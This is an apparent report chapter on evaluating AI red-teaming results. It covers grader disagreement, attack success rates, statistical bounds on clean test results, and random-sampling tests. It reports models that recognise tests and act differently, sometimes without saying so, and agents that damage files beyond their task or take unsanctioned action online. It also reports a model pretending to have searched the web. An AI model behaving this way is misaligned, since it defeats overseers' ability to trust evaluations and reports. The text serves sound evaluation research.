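After testing, someone has to review the recorded outputs and decide which ones are failures. This is easy when the test is whether the loan software keeps running after the credit bureau's server goes down. Text is much harder to grade. Suppose the provider adds a chatbot that answers applicants' questions, and testers try to make it help with fraud. One tester asks how to fake a payslip, and the chatbot complies, but it only suggests typing in a higher salary and using good paper.

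The provider first needs a criterion for failure, such as "any reply that would help someone deceive a lender". A grader, which may be a person, a rule or a program, then applies it to each reply. If the grader gives scores, the provider also needs a cut-off, which is the lowest score that counts as a failure. The attack success rate is the number of failures divided by the number of attempts. If 60 of 1,000 replies score at least 3 on a five-point harm scale, and 15 of those score 5, the rate is 6 per cent with a cut-off of 3 and 1.5 per cent with a cut-off of 5.

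Another language model now often grades the results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) says this is because automated grading can handle many results and treats different models consistently. However, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices for making such evaluations valid and reproducible "are only beginning to emerge".

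### Compliance and harm

The chatbot did what the tester asked, but its payslip advice would probably not fool a lender. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between instruction compliance (whether the model did what the request asked) and harmful consequence (whether the output could cause harm). Many graders mix the two. Some only look for a refusal, so they would count the payslip advice as a successful attack, while others check whether the text itself is unsafe.

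Counting every compliant reply as a failure can exaggerate the danger. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* found that earlier graders significantly overstated how well attacks worked, compared with human judgement. One reason was that attacks that got past a model's safety training also tended to make the model less capable, so the attacker received a compliant but poor answer. Counting only instructions that work can understate the danger, because a model that complies with a request for weapon instructions but gets them wrong may give correct ones after its next upgrade.

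Wan and colleagues used different criteria for a successful attack depending on how severe the request was. For requests about weapons or hacking, an attack succeeded if the model agreed and provided steps towards the goal, even if the steps would not fully work. A model that agreed to explain bomb-making but then gave a recipe for sauce had not failed. For requests for fake news or insults, the output had to be able to cause harm, so obvious jokes did not count. This approach is sensible, but someone still has to decide which requests are severe.

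A system can also cause harm while doing exactly what an honest user wants. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 150 harmless programming tasks. Each task has one automatic test for whether the AI agent completed it and another for a particular kind of damage. In one task, the agent had to merge two files so that running the program again would not duplicate text. An agent could do this by emptying the second file, which nobody had asked it to touch. Leading agents completed 95 per cent of the tasks on average, but only 37 per cent without the damage. The researchers had selected tasks on which weaker agents had already caused damage, so the 37 per cent figure does not estimate how often agents cause damage in ordinary work. But a provider that recorded only task completion would have reported 95 per cent and missed the damage.

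### Eight graders on the same outputs

Researchers often leave the definition of harm to whoever built their grader. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that 66 reported an attack success rate, yet only 5 of the 76 developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Another 23 adopted a definition from earlier work, and 18 relied on whatever the grading model classified as harmful (some papers did both).

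To find out how much the choice of grader matters, the researchers applied eight graders to the same outputs. They ran two attacks on small versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, using 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used dataset. This produced 2,080 responses. One grader checked for 37 refusal phrases and counted any response containing none of them as a successful attack. Three were classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as safe and unsafe. The other four used the same language model, GPT-4o, with different instructions.

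The first author also labelled the 1,040 responses to one of the attacks, which adds a string of characters to each request. By that count, 48 attacks succeeded. The table compares the graders with these labels:

| Grader | Success rate, Llama 2 | Success rate, Llama 3 | Successes missed | False alarms | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – | – |
| Refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 | 0.69 |
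| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 | 0.79 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 | 0.65 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o, score, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, verdict, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, score, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, verdict, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 | 0.81 |

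Cohen's kappa, in the last column, measures how much two graders agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of responses on which the grader and the annotator agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each gave its verdicts at random, at its usual rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. OpenAI Moderation agreed with the annotator on 92.3 per cent of the responses, but its kappa is only 0.21, because most attacks failed and chance alone would have produced 90.3 per cent agreement. A grader that called every response harmless would have agreed with the annotator 95.4 per cent of the time and had a kappa of zero.

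A grader can also get the right rate by making errors that cancel out. GPT-4o, when asked for a score but given no criteria, flagged 48 responses, as many as the annotator, but 16 of them were false alarms. A provider that used this list to decide what to repair would have worked on 16 harmless responses and missed 16 real failures. The grader's rate also depended heavily on the cut-off. It was 4.6 per cent when a score of 3 out of 5 was enough to count as a success, but 1.3 per cent when only a 5 counted, as in some papers.

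Two of the graders gave opposite results on which model was weaker. The HarmBench classifier found more successful attacks on Llama 2, OpenAI Moderation found more on Llama 3, and the annotator found little difference. The HarmBench classifier had missed 14 Llama 3 responses to requests for misinformation, such as fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation was given only the responses, not the requests, and flagged many in which Llama 3 refused to help with bombs or other weapons, apparently because the refusals mentioned the weapons. After the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, the OpenAI Moderation gap was statistically significant but the HarmBench gap was not.

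Large differences depended less on the choice of grader. The second attack, which disables a model's internal tendency to refuse, worked far better than the first according to all eight graders, although the measured gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points.

The study is limited by its use of one annotator, old models and requests from a single English dataset. Another person's labels might have ranked the graders differently, so the kappas are a weak guide to choosing a grader. The spread in success rates, from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent, does not depend on the annotator because it comes from the graders' verdicts on the same text.

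### When two success rates are comparable

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft Research set two conditions for comparing success rates. The first, which they call conceptual coherence, is that the rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare. The second is that each rate must validly measure its quantity.

They found that one study failed the first condition. It reported success rates of 89 per cent for one attack and 31 per cent for another, but the first was tried 392 times on each request and the second only once. Extra tries raise the success rate even if the attack is no better, as with the broker's reworded loan applications.

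The second condition fails if the test requests do not match the criterion. One study reported that attacks in its "political activities" category succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time against two OpenAI models. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in that category against OpenAI's usage policy. They found one request that would clearly break the policy if answered, seven that were borderline, and two that were clearly harmless. Several only asked whether the model could do something, such as write campaign material, so a plain "yes" might have counted as a successful attack.

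Even with sound requests and the same grader, a comparison can go wrong. If α is the true success rate, the grader will on average report:

reported rate = (detection rate × α) + (false alarm rate × (1 − α))

Suppose a bank is choosing between two chatbots and tests each with 200 attacks, half of which really succeed. For chatbot A, the grader catches 76 of the 100 real successes and wrongly flags 16 of the 100 failed attacks, so it reports 92 successes, or 46 per cent. For chatbot B, it catches 90 and wrongly flags 30, so it reports 120 successes, or 60 per cent. The bank would buy A, although the two chatbots are equally safe and the grader was right 80 per cent of the time on both.

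A grader can misjudge one model more often than others when that model has an unusual way of refusing. *Comparison requires valid measurement* cites researchers who noticed that their graders often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models. In another of its examples, a rule-based grader gave an attack a success rate of 24 per cent on Claude Haiku and 40 per cent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but a ChatGPT grader reversed the order, with 64 per cent on Haiku and 36 per cent on Sonnet.

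These conditions do not apply to red teaming that only looks for examples of failure, where one success is enough.

### How a provider can move its own result

Suppose a regulator allowed an attack success rate of at most 5 per cent for the Llama 3 responses in the table. Five of the eight graders would fail the model and three would pass it, based on the same 520 responses. The AI Act's requirement to set metrics and thresholds in advance does not prevent this disagreement if the provider writes down "attack success rate, at most 5 per cent" and chooses the grader later.

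An honest choice of grader can still lower the reported failure rate. *MUSE* (2026), which presents a platform for safety testing, compared two graders on 190 conversation turns. GPT-4o judged that the tested models had complied in 12.1 per cent of them, and GPT-5.2 in 4.7 per cent. The paper chose GPT-5.2, partly because GPT-4o was also the attacker and one of the models under test. That is a good reason, but a supervisor who saw only the final figure would not know that the choice had reduced the rate by more than half on this sample.

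The loan model has the same problem even though no language model grades it. The provider may refuse at most 7 per cent of good borrowers, but it has to define "good". Suppose 1,000 past borrowers eventually repaid, 100 of them after a late payment, and the model refuses 45 of the 900 punctual borrowers and 35 of the 100 late ones. The model refuses 8 per cent and fails if everyone who repaid counts as good, but it refuses 5 per cent and passes if only punctual borrowers count. Either definition is defensible, so a supervisor needs to know which one the provider used and whether it tried the other.

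To check how failures were counted, the supervisor needs the criterion, the grader's exact version and instructions, the cut-off, and preferably the outputs themselves. If the outputs are stored, the supervisor can regrade the test without rerunning it. The five sample outputs that the EU Code of Practice normally requires are too few for regrading.

### Remedies and their costs

Writing down the criterion and threshold before the test takes little effort, but people who have not yet seen any outputs are unlikely to think of a case like the sauce recipe. Wan and colleagues wrote their criterion after a pilot in which the annotator labelled 520 responses, then finalized it before labelling the responses they reported. A provider could do the same, as long as it grades fresh outputs after the pilot and keeps both versions of the criterion.

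Using several graders mostly takes computing time, and their disagreements show which responses people should check. In the study by Wan and colleagues, all eight graders agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, and the other 112 contained 39 of the 48 successes. If the annotator had read only those 112 and accepted the unanimous verdicts on the rest, they would have read almost 90% fewer responses and missed at most three successes, since Llama Guard 3 missed only three in total.

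Using several graders works only if they make different mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated graders with human labels for 6,642 outputs from attacks on language models. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, the graders did only slightly better than chance on average. On some types of request, they agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. The sample was unusually hard because another automated grader had already flagged every output in it, which excluded most of the easy refusals. But flagged outputs are the ones counted as successful attacks, so errors on them matter a great deal.

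The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of attempts. If a grader wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless replies, an attacker who tries 1,000 times and gets only harmless replies still has a 63 per cent chance of recording at least one success. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest reported success rate relied on many samples, and it had the lowest rate once the researchers corrected for false alarms.

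A regulator could instead require everyone to use the same official grader. In *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026), five language models graded the same 330 responses, and their average harm scores ranged from 3.17 to 3.58 out of 5. A single grader would remove that variation and prevent providers from choosing a lenient one. But it would not make chatbots A and B comparable, because the same grader can make different errors on different systems. Its blind spots would also affect evaluations across the whole industry.

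Providers could also learn to exploit an official grader's preferences. *A Coin Flip for Safety* mentions earlier research in which an apologetic opening alone shifted graders' preferences by up to 98 per cent. A regulator could keep the grader secret and replace it regularly, but providers would then have the same complaint as the banks that objected to the Federal Reserve's opaque tests. The automatic tests in *VeriHarm-Bench* are harder to manipulate this way because they check facts, such as whether a file is empty. However, they suit only harms that a program can detect, and someone still had to decide that emptying the file was harmful.

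Human labels make it possible to correct a grader's rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the grader's errors from a sample that people have labelled, then adjusting the result. For attack success, the adjustment is:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

For chatbot A this gives (46 − 16) / (76 − 16), or 50 per cent, and for B it gives (60 − 30) / (90 − 30), also 50 per cent. The correction needs separate labels for each chatbot. If the bank saved money by using A's error rates for both, B's corrected rate would be (60 − 16) / (76 − 16), or 73 per cent, and the false gap between the chatbots would grow from 14 points to 23.

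*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found such an effect when comparing two models' answers to exam questions. In one subject, sharing error rates between the models made the better one look worse, with high apparent confidence. The formula also becomes unstable when the grader is weak, because its detection and false alarm rates are nearly equal. The provider then divides by their difference, which is close to zero, so a small mistake in the labels can greatly change the result.

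### What subject experts add

Labels are only useful if the people who write them can recognise a failure. A fraud investigator could say whether the chatbot's payslip would fool a lender, but the provider's engineers could only guess. Wan and colleagues had the same problem when labelling. An annotator who can program can judge whether a piece of code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country's history because it sounds plausible. They therefore advise researchers to report the annotators' relevant expertise.

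Automated graders seem to need this help most in fields such as finance. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six language models judge whether a chatbot's replies were safe. On English requests about violence and similar harms, the graders' agreement scored 0.60 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure like kappa that works for more than two graders. On advice and automated decisions in areas such as finance and hiring, it scored −0.04, slightly worse than chance. One grader often overlooked missing warnings on topics such as credit scores. In one case, it rated an English reply safe but the Hindi translation unsafe for lack of a warning. The graders were mostly small or older models, so newer ones may do better, but a lender should check that before relying on them.

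Expert grading is expensive and slow, which RAND identifies as a constraint on large evaluations. Experts also disagree with each other. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot replies using shared instructions. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and was lowest on suicide and self-harm. Interviews suggested that they disagreed because of different priorities rather than carelessness. For example, one psychiatrist put safety first, while another cared more about keeping the person engaged.

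*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) got much better agreement by asking about specific behaviour, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts. Mental health clinicians who rated 90 simulated conversations agreed with each other at 0.77, and an automated grader agreed with their consensus at 0.81. The clinicians had trained together and worked for the company that ran the study, which probably raised their agreement. A detailed checklist also leaves less room for clinical judgement, so a reply could meet every item and still be wrong for the person who receives it.

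Where experts still disagree after using such a checklist, averaging their results may hide a disagreement about whether the system should pass. If three experts find failure rates of 2, 3 and 9 per cent, the average is below a 5 per cent limit, but one of them would have failed the system. The provider should report all three figures and the experts' reasons, so that the authority can decide whose criterion to apply.

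## What a test result can prove

Suppose the provider sends its chatbot 520 requests for help with fraud, and a grader who makes no mistakes finds no failures. The provider cannot use this result to prove to the bank that the chatbot is safe, because a chatbot that sometimes helps with fraud would also pass if none of the 520 requests happened to trigger a failure.

### What a clean result rules out

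If the chatbot fails on a share p of such requests, it handles any one of them safely with probability 1 − p, and n independent requests without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A chatbot that fails once in 1,000 requests therefore has a 0.999⁵²⁰, or 59 per cent, chance of handling 520 requests without a failure. If an authority considers that failure rate unacceptable, this is the chance of false certification, meaning a clean result from a system whose true failure rate is too high.

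The result does rule out much higher rates. To find the limit, the provider looks for the value of p at which a clean result would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. For 520 tests it gives 0.58 per cent, while the exact formula gives 0.57 per cent, or one failure in 174 requests.

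The provider can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.57 per cent. This means that a chatbot with a higher rate would have produced a clean result less than 5 per cent of the time. It does not mean that this chatbot has a 95 per cent probability of being below the limit. A chatbot with a failure rate of 0.57 per cent would help with fraud about 115 times a year if it received 20,000 such requests annually.

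If the test finds a failure, the provider needs a larger sample to support the same claim. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control programs on simulated robots, calculates that certifying a failure rate below 5 per cent with 90 per cent confidence takes 45 runs if none fails and 77 if one does. It recommends adding runs only while certification still looks feasible. That saves money, but the provider has to account for the extra chance of passing. If it stops after 45 clean runs but continues to 77 whenever it sees one failure, a system with a true failure rate of 5 per cent will pass 14.5 per cent of the time instead of 10.

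Testing alone is not a practical way to show that a failure rate is very low. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a rate below one in a billion would take about three billion runs without a failure. It suggests proving mathematically that most inputs are safe and testing only the rest. Engineers might be able to do this for the ordinary code around the loan model, for example by proving that the code sends every application with a blank income field to a loan officer. Proofs about the model itself are much harder. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reports that exact proofs become impractical for neural networks with more than a few thousand neurons.

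### How much a clean result should change a decision

An upper limit alone is not enough for the provider to decide whether to release the chatbot. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) offers a way to make that decision from the test result. Kaur works for a company, APIsec Research Labs, but the argument rests on elementary probability, so readers can check it themselves.

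The method compares two possibilities. Either the chatbot is unsafe and fails at a rate pᵤ, or it is acceptable and fails at a lower rate pₛ. Kaur's examples set pₛ at half of pᵤ, because safety reports most often claim a reduction of 50 per cent. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean result from the unsafe chatbot divided by the chance of one from the acceptable chatbot:

Λ = ((1 − pᵤ) / (1 − pₛ))ⁿ

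A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence that the chatbot is acceptable. If the unsafe rate is 0.1 per cent and the acceptable rate is 0.05 per cent, the chance of 520 clean tests is 59.4 per cent for an unsafe chatbot and 77.1 per cent for an acceptable one, which gives a ratio of 0.77. Multiplying the odds that the chatbot is unsafe before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. Someone who thought the chatbot equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable should lower the chance that it is unsafe from 50 to 44 per cent.

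Whether 44 per cent is low enough depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe chatbot divided by the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Release makes sense once the odds that the chatbot is unsafe have fallen to 1/L or lower, so the test has to produce a ratio of at most:

1 / (L × prior odds)

If missing a danger is 100 times as bad as a needless delay and the prior odds are even, the ratio must be 0.01 or lower. Solving for n, the provider needs 915 tests without a failure at an unsafe rate of 1 per cent, 9,204 at 0.1 per cent, and 92,097 at 0.01 per cent.

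Kaur concludes that tests of ordinary size can be good evidence about common failures but not about rare ones. To keep the risk of wrongly certifying a system below 5 per cent, a test needs 299 items if the system fails 1 per cent of the time and 2,995 if it fails 0.1 per cent of the time. Of eight public test sets in the study, seven have at least 299 items and none has as many as 2,995. For the rarest and most serious harms, Kaur thinks developers should stop enlarging their benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

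Comparing two systems takes far more tests than checking one. If one chatbot fails on 1 per cent of requests and another on 0.5 per cent, a bank would need to test each on about 3,700 requests to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With 520 requests each, it would usually find no statistically significant difference.

### What experts still have to supply

Kaur writes that the boundary between what a test can and cannot prove is "calculable rather than merely a matter of judgment". The calculation is sound, but someone has to supply the numbers that go into it, and reasonable people could choose very different ones. The table starts from Kaur's figure of 915 tests, and each later row changes only the assumptions it names:

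| Assumptions | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| Unsafe rate 1%, acceptable rate 0.5%, even prior odds, missed danger costs 100 times a delay | 915 |
| Prior chance that the chatbot is unsafe is 10% | 478 |
| Missed danger costs 10 times a delay | 458 |
| Missed danger costs 1,000 times a delay | 1,372 |
| Acceptable rate 0.1% | 509 |
| Acceptable rate 0.9% | 4,562 |
| Prior chance 10%, and missed danger costs 10 times a delay | 21 |

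A provider that trusts its engineers and worries about its launch date might choose the assumptions in the last row and stop after 21 tests, while an authority concerned about fraud victims could ask for 1,372. Both would have calculated correctly from different assumptions.

The harm rate is the most awkward input, because the provider is testing partly to learn it. Kaur accepts that few published estimates exist and that the study's rates are assumptions. The formula also depends on the test requests resembling the ones the chatbot will receive in use, which only someone who knows the bank's customers can judge.

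The formula is still useful for accountability because it makes these assumptions explicit. Kaur wants developers to report the exact numbers of tests and failures, and the prior odds and relative costs behind their standard of proof. A supervisor who disagreed with an assumption could then change it and recalculate. This is seldom possible today. In nine public documents about leading AI models, Kaur found only one harm measure for which the developer had given the exact numbers of both failures and tests.

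Levy and Perl would take some of these choices away from the provider. In their scheme, an authority publicly sets the acceptable failure probability and the range of input variations the system must handle, and the provider measures the system against both. Levy and Perl compare the authority's decision to setting a speed limit, where society accepts some accidents in return for mobility, and concede that it involves "subjective regulatory judgment". Their certificate would not cover deliberate attacks or fairness, so it would leave out much of what an authority wants to know about a loan model.

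Levy and Perl's measuring method also has trouble with very low rates. It makes many slightly altered copies of an input and records the model's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer for each. It fits a bell curve to those scores to estimate how often a wrong answer would score highest overall. On networks of about 300 neurons, its estimates came within 1 per cent of exact calculations. But Levy and Perl's main example is an emergency braking system held to aviation's limit of one failure in a billion operating hours. At that rate, a slight misfit at the edge of the curve could change the estimate by a large factor. They then average the estimates over many images and use Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on sampling error, to calculate how many images they need. For scores between 0 and 1, getting the average right to within one in a billion with 99 per cent confidence would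 take about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images.

### When 520 tests count as fewer

The formula (1 − p)ⁿ assumes that the tests are independent, but test writers often produce many versions of the same request, such as 25 ways of asking how to fake a payslip. If the chatbot refuses one, it will probably refuse most of the others, so the later versions add less information.

Kaur adjusts for this with a standard formula from survey research. If m is the number of items in each family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family, then:

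effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If 520 tests come in families of 25 and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, 520 is divided by 1 + 24 × 0.1, or 3.4, so the tests count as about 153 independent tests. If the correlation were 1, every family would pass or fail as a whole, and the 520 tests would count as about 21, the number of families.

Using 153 in the rule of three would raise the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.57 to about 2 per cent. Kaur warns that this is only a rough guide and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary from one family to another. That model gives an upper limit of about 1.2 per cent for the same family size and correlation. The shortcut therefore sets the limit too high for this clean result, but the provider's original 0.57 per cent is still only about half what it should be.

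The provider also has to say what it is counting. Kaur cites the 2023 report on Claude 2, in which Anthropic, the model's developer, tested 328 prompts and found a response worse than a standard refusal for four of them (1.2 per cent). But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. A claim about real use would need that number, because users receive individual responses.

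### Could the method have found a failure?

A clean result may also mean that the testers used a method that could not have found a failure. Kaur's formula can account for this. Let q₁ be the chance that a method finds a failure in an unsafe system, and q₀ the chance that it reports one in an acceptable system. The likelihood ratio for one clean attempt is (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). If a method reports failures in 90 per cent of unsafe systems and 10 per cent of acceptable ones, the ratio is 0.1/0.9, so one clean attempt cuts the odds that the system is unsafe to a ninth of their previous value.

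If the team succeeds against 90 per cent of both sound and unsound systems, the ratio is 1, and neither success nor failure changes the odds that a system is unsound. Testers of the loan model would have this problem if they counted every approval of a reworded application as a successful attack, because some of those applicants deserve a loan and a sound model would approve them too. An attack success rate of 90 per cent is therefore weak evidence about a system's safety unless the testers also report the same attack's success rate against a system known to be sound.

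For this calculation, an attempt means a whole campaign. An expert who sends 100 requests, adapting each one to the last answer, has made one attempt. A second, independent attempt requires starting again with a different tester. A provider that counted the 100 requests separately would greatly exaggerate its evidence.

To estimate q₁, testers need a positive control, a case where they already know the failure exists. *Doc2Harness* (2026) uses such controls when it tests software that runs coding agents. In one test, the software must stop an agent from using a link to read a file outside its workspace. The software would also pass if the link were broken, so the testers check that the file is readable by opening the same link another way. If it is not, they record the test as failed, whatever the software did.

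The provider of the loan model could plant a fault in a copy, for example by training it to approve anyone who calls themselves a consultant. It could then give the copy to ten test teams without telling them about the fault. If eight teams found it, the provider would estimate q₁ at 80 per cent, although with only ten teams the 95 per cent range runs from 44 to 97 per cent. Real faults may also be harder to find than planted ones. Estimating q₀ is harder still, because the provider needs a reference system that it knows to be acceptable.

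### One failure compared with a clean result

If testers can repeatedly get a chatbot to produce a convincing false payslip, they have proved that it can do so, but no number of failed attempts would prove that it can't. This difference can matter in law because the EU's ban on AI systems that generate abuse images depends partly on whether such output is a reproducible outcome, and repeating the output is direct evidence that it is.

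One failure is much weaker evidence of how often the chatbot fails, and it can even count in the chatbot's favour. If an unsafe chatbot fails on 1 per cent of requests and an acceptable one on 0.5 per cent, 520 requests would produce an average of 5.2 failures from the unsafe chatbot and 2.6 from the acceptable one. A single failure is below both averages, so it is evidence that the chatbot is acceptable, with a likelihood ratio (unsafe to acceptable) of 0.15. If the rates are 0.1 and 0.05 per cent instead, the ratio is 1.54 and the same result counts against the chatbot.

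Kaur uses such comparisons to argue that a clean result is often stronger evidence than a single failure. For 520 tests, this is true whenever the unsafe rate is above about 0.13 per cent. But above about 0.27 per cent, a single failure is also evidence that the chatbot is acceptable, and the clean result is just stronger evidence of the same thing. A clean result therefore outweighs a failure that counts against the chatbot only when the unsafe rate is between about 0.13 and 0.27 per cent, which is quite a narrow range.

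### From the test to real use

These calculations cover only requests like the ones in the test. A chatbot that refuses to help with fraud in English but always helps in Polish would produce a clean result on 520 English requests but fail every time at a branch where the fraudsters write in Polish. Kaur states formally that, without an assumption linking the test to real use, a clean result puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use.

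Kaur also compared two widely used sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 messages from real chatbot users. The test requests were about three times as similar to each other as to the real messages. The sets therefore do not represent ordinary use, and their designers never intended them to. They might still resemble real attackers' requests, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of such requests to compare them with.

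### Models that recognise tests

Some language models can detect when they are being tested, because the text they read may reveal it. The loan model effectively cannot, because it receives the same kinds of numbers in a test as in use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of its own earlier work. Depending on the type of conventional test, it labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of the test transcripts as tests, compared with 5.38 per cent of real conversations. Obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py", seemed to be enough.

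Recognising a test distorts the result only if the model changes its behaviour. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* found that models sometimes do, and in more than one direction. A model may try harder to pass, or it may help with a harmful request more readily because it sees no real consequences. Testers therefore cannot correct for this by adding a safety margin, since they do not know whether the test made the model look better or worse.

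Developers usually measure how often a model recognises tests by counting how often its written reasoning mentions being tested. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite a case where this count fell although recognition rose. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked two of Anthropic's models after each interaction whether it had been a test. Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5 per cent of the time, up from 12.5 per cent for the older Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being tested without prompting only 2.3 per cent of the time, down from 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found very few such mentions and considers it likely that models sometimes recognise a test without mentioning it in their reasoning.

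A model can still behave differently in tests when its reasoning no longer mentions testing. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams used models trained to write code in a particular style more often during tests. After they removed every detectable mention of testing from one model's reasoning, it still used the style 7 percentage points more often in tests than in ordinary work. In a smaller model, the gap was 65.3 points.

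Researchers have therefore looked inside models for signs that they recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models. Given one test prompt and one ordinary prompt, the best classifier for each model picked out the test more than 70 per cent of the time. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* gives a reason to doubt that such results show models recognising tests, because the classifiers it examined responded mainly to the layout of standard benchmarks. If the models themselves respond only to layout, testers could fix the problem by rewriting their prompts. Until then, a model that behaves differently when it sees a benchmark's layout will still give misleading results, whether or not it recognises that it is being tested.

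Donnelly and colleagues checked methods for detecting whether a model recognises that it is being tested. They trained a reference model to print the symbol § in its answer when it recognised a test, but not to mention this in its reasoning. They then tried three families of methods for reading a model's internal activity, and none consistently predicted the symbol better than chance. The researchers consider this case easier than real ones, so a detector of this kind finding no recognition is not yet good evidence that a model mistook a test for real use.

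Another remedy is to change the model's internal activity during the test. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* did this with a model trained to behave differently in tests, and the model then behaved as it did in ordinary use. This requires access to the model's internal workings, which external evaluators rarely get. Testers also cannot be sure that a correction that works on a specially trained model will work on one that learned to recognise tests by itself. Making the test more realistic requires less access but can be risky. In a British government test in July 2026, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet, according to a report quoted by Willison (2026).

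Sometimes an evaluator can honestly report only that a test was inconclusive. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. An authority that accepts only a pass or a fail would discourage evaluators from doing the same.

### The case for random sampling

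The most direct way to make a test resemble real use is to draw its cases at random from real use. In *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023), Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms urged the EU to make such sampling the core of the AI Act, which legislators were still negotiating. Nessler and Hochreiter are machine-learning researchers, and Doms works for TÜV Austria, a certification company that could expect more business from such a rule.

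They would require three things of a provider:

- It defines the system's area of use precisely enough that an independent engineer could draw random cases from it.
- It derives minimum performance levels from an analysis of the risks.
- It tests the finished system on independent random cases that had no influence on its development.

One argument is that nobody can predict what a model with millions of parameters has learned. It may handle several similar cases correctly and fail on another that looks much like them, so the only way to know its failure rate is to measure it. The measurement applies to future use only if every case in the area of use had a known chance of being selected for the test. A provider that picks cases because they seem representative cannot calculate a margin of error for the cases it left out.

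Nessler and colleagues also reject fixed test sets for certification, because information about them eventually reaches developers and influences training. By that standard, China's rule for chatbots is not strict enough, since the random questions come from the provider's own question bank. The EU's Article 9 requires thresholds fixed in advance, as Nessler and colleagues wanted, but it does not require random samples.

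For the loan model, the provider could test on random applications that the bank receives after training has ended. However, nobody finds out whether refused applicants would have repaid. To learn this, the bank could lend to a random sample of them and treat any losses as a cost of the test. That would be expensive, but no other test on the provider's list would directly measure how many good borrowers the model refuses.

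Williams and colleagues at OpenAI have applied random sampling to chatbots. They take a random sample of conversations with an older model, remove the last reply from each, and have the new model write a replacement. An automated grader counts the misbehaviour in the new replies to forecast how often the new model will misbehave. After release, they run the same grader on real conversations to check the forecast. The new model has much less reason to suspect a test with this method, and it showed signs of suspecting one about as often as it did in real use.

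Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Where the frequency of a type of misbehaviour changed at least 1.5-fold, their forecasts got the direction right 84 per cent of the time. OpenAI's usual test prompts, chosen because they had caused trouble before, cover only disallowed content, such as sexual material. For changes of that size in disallowed content, the forecasts got the direction right 92 per cent of the time and the test prompts 54 per cent. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. The worst forecast was for using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers blame differences between their simulation and the real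 service.

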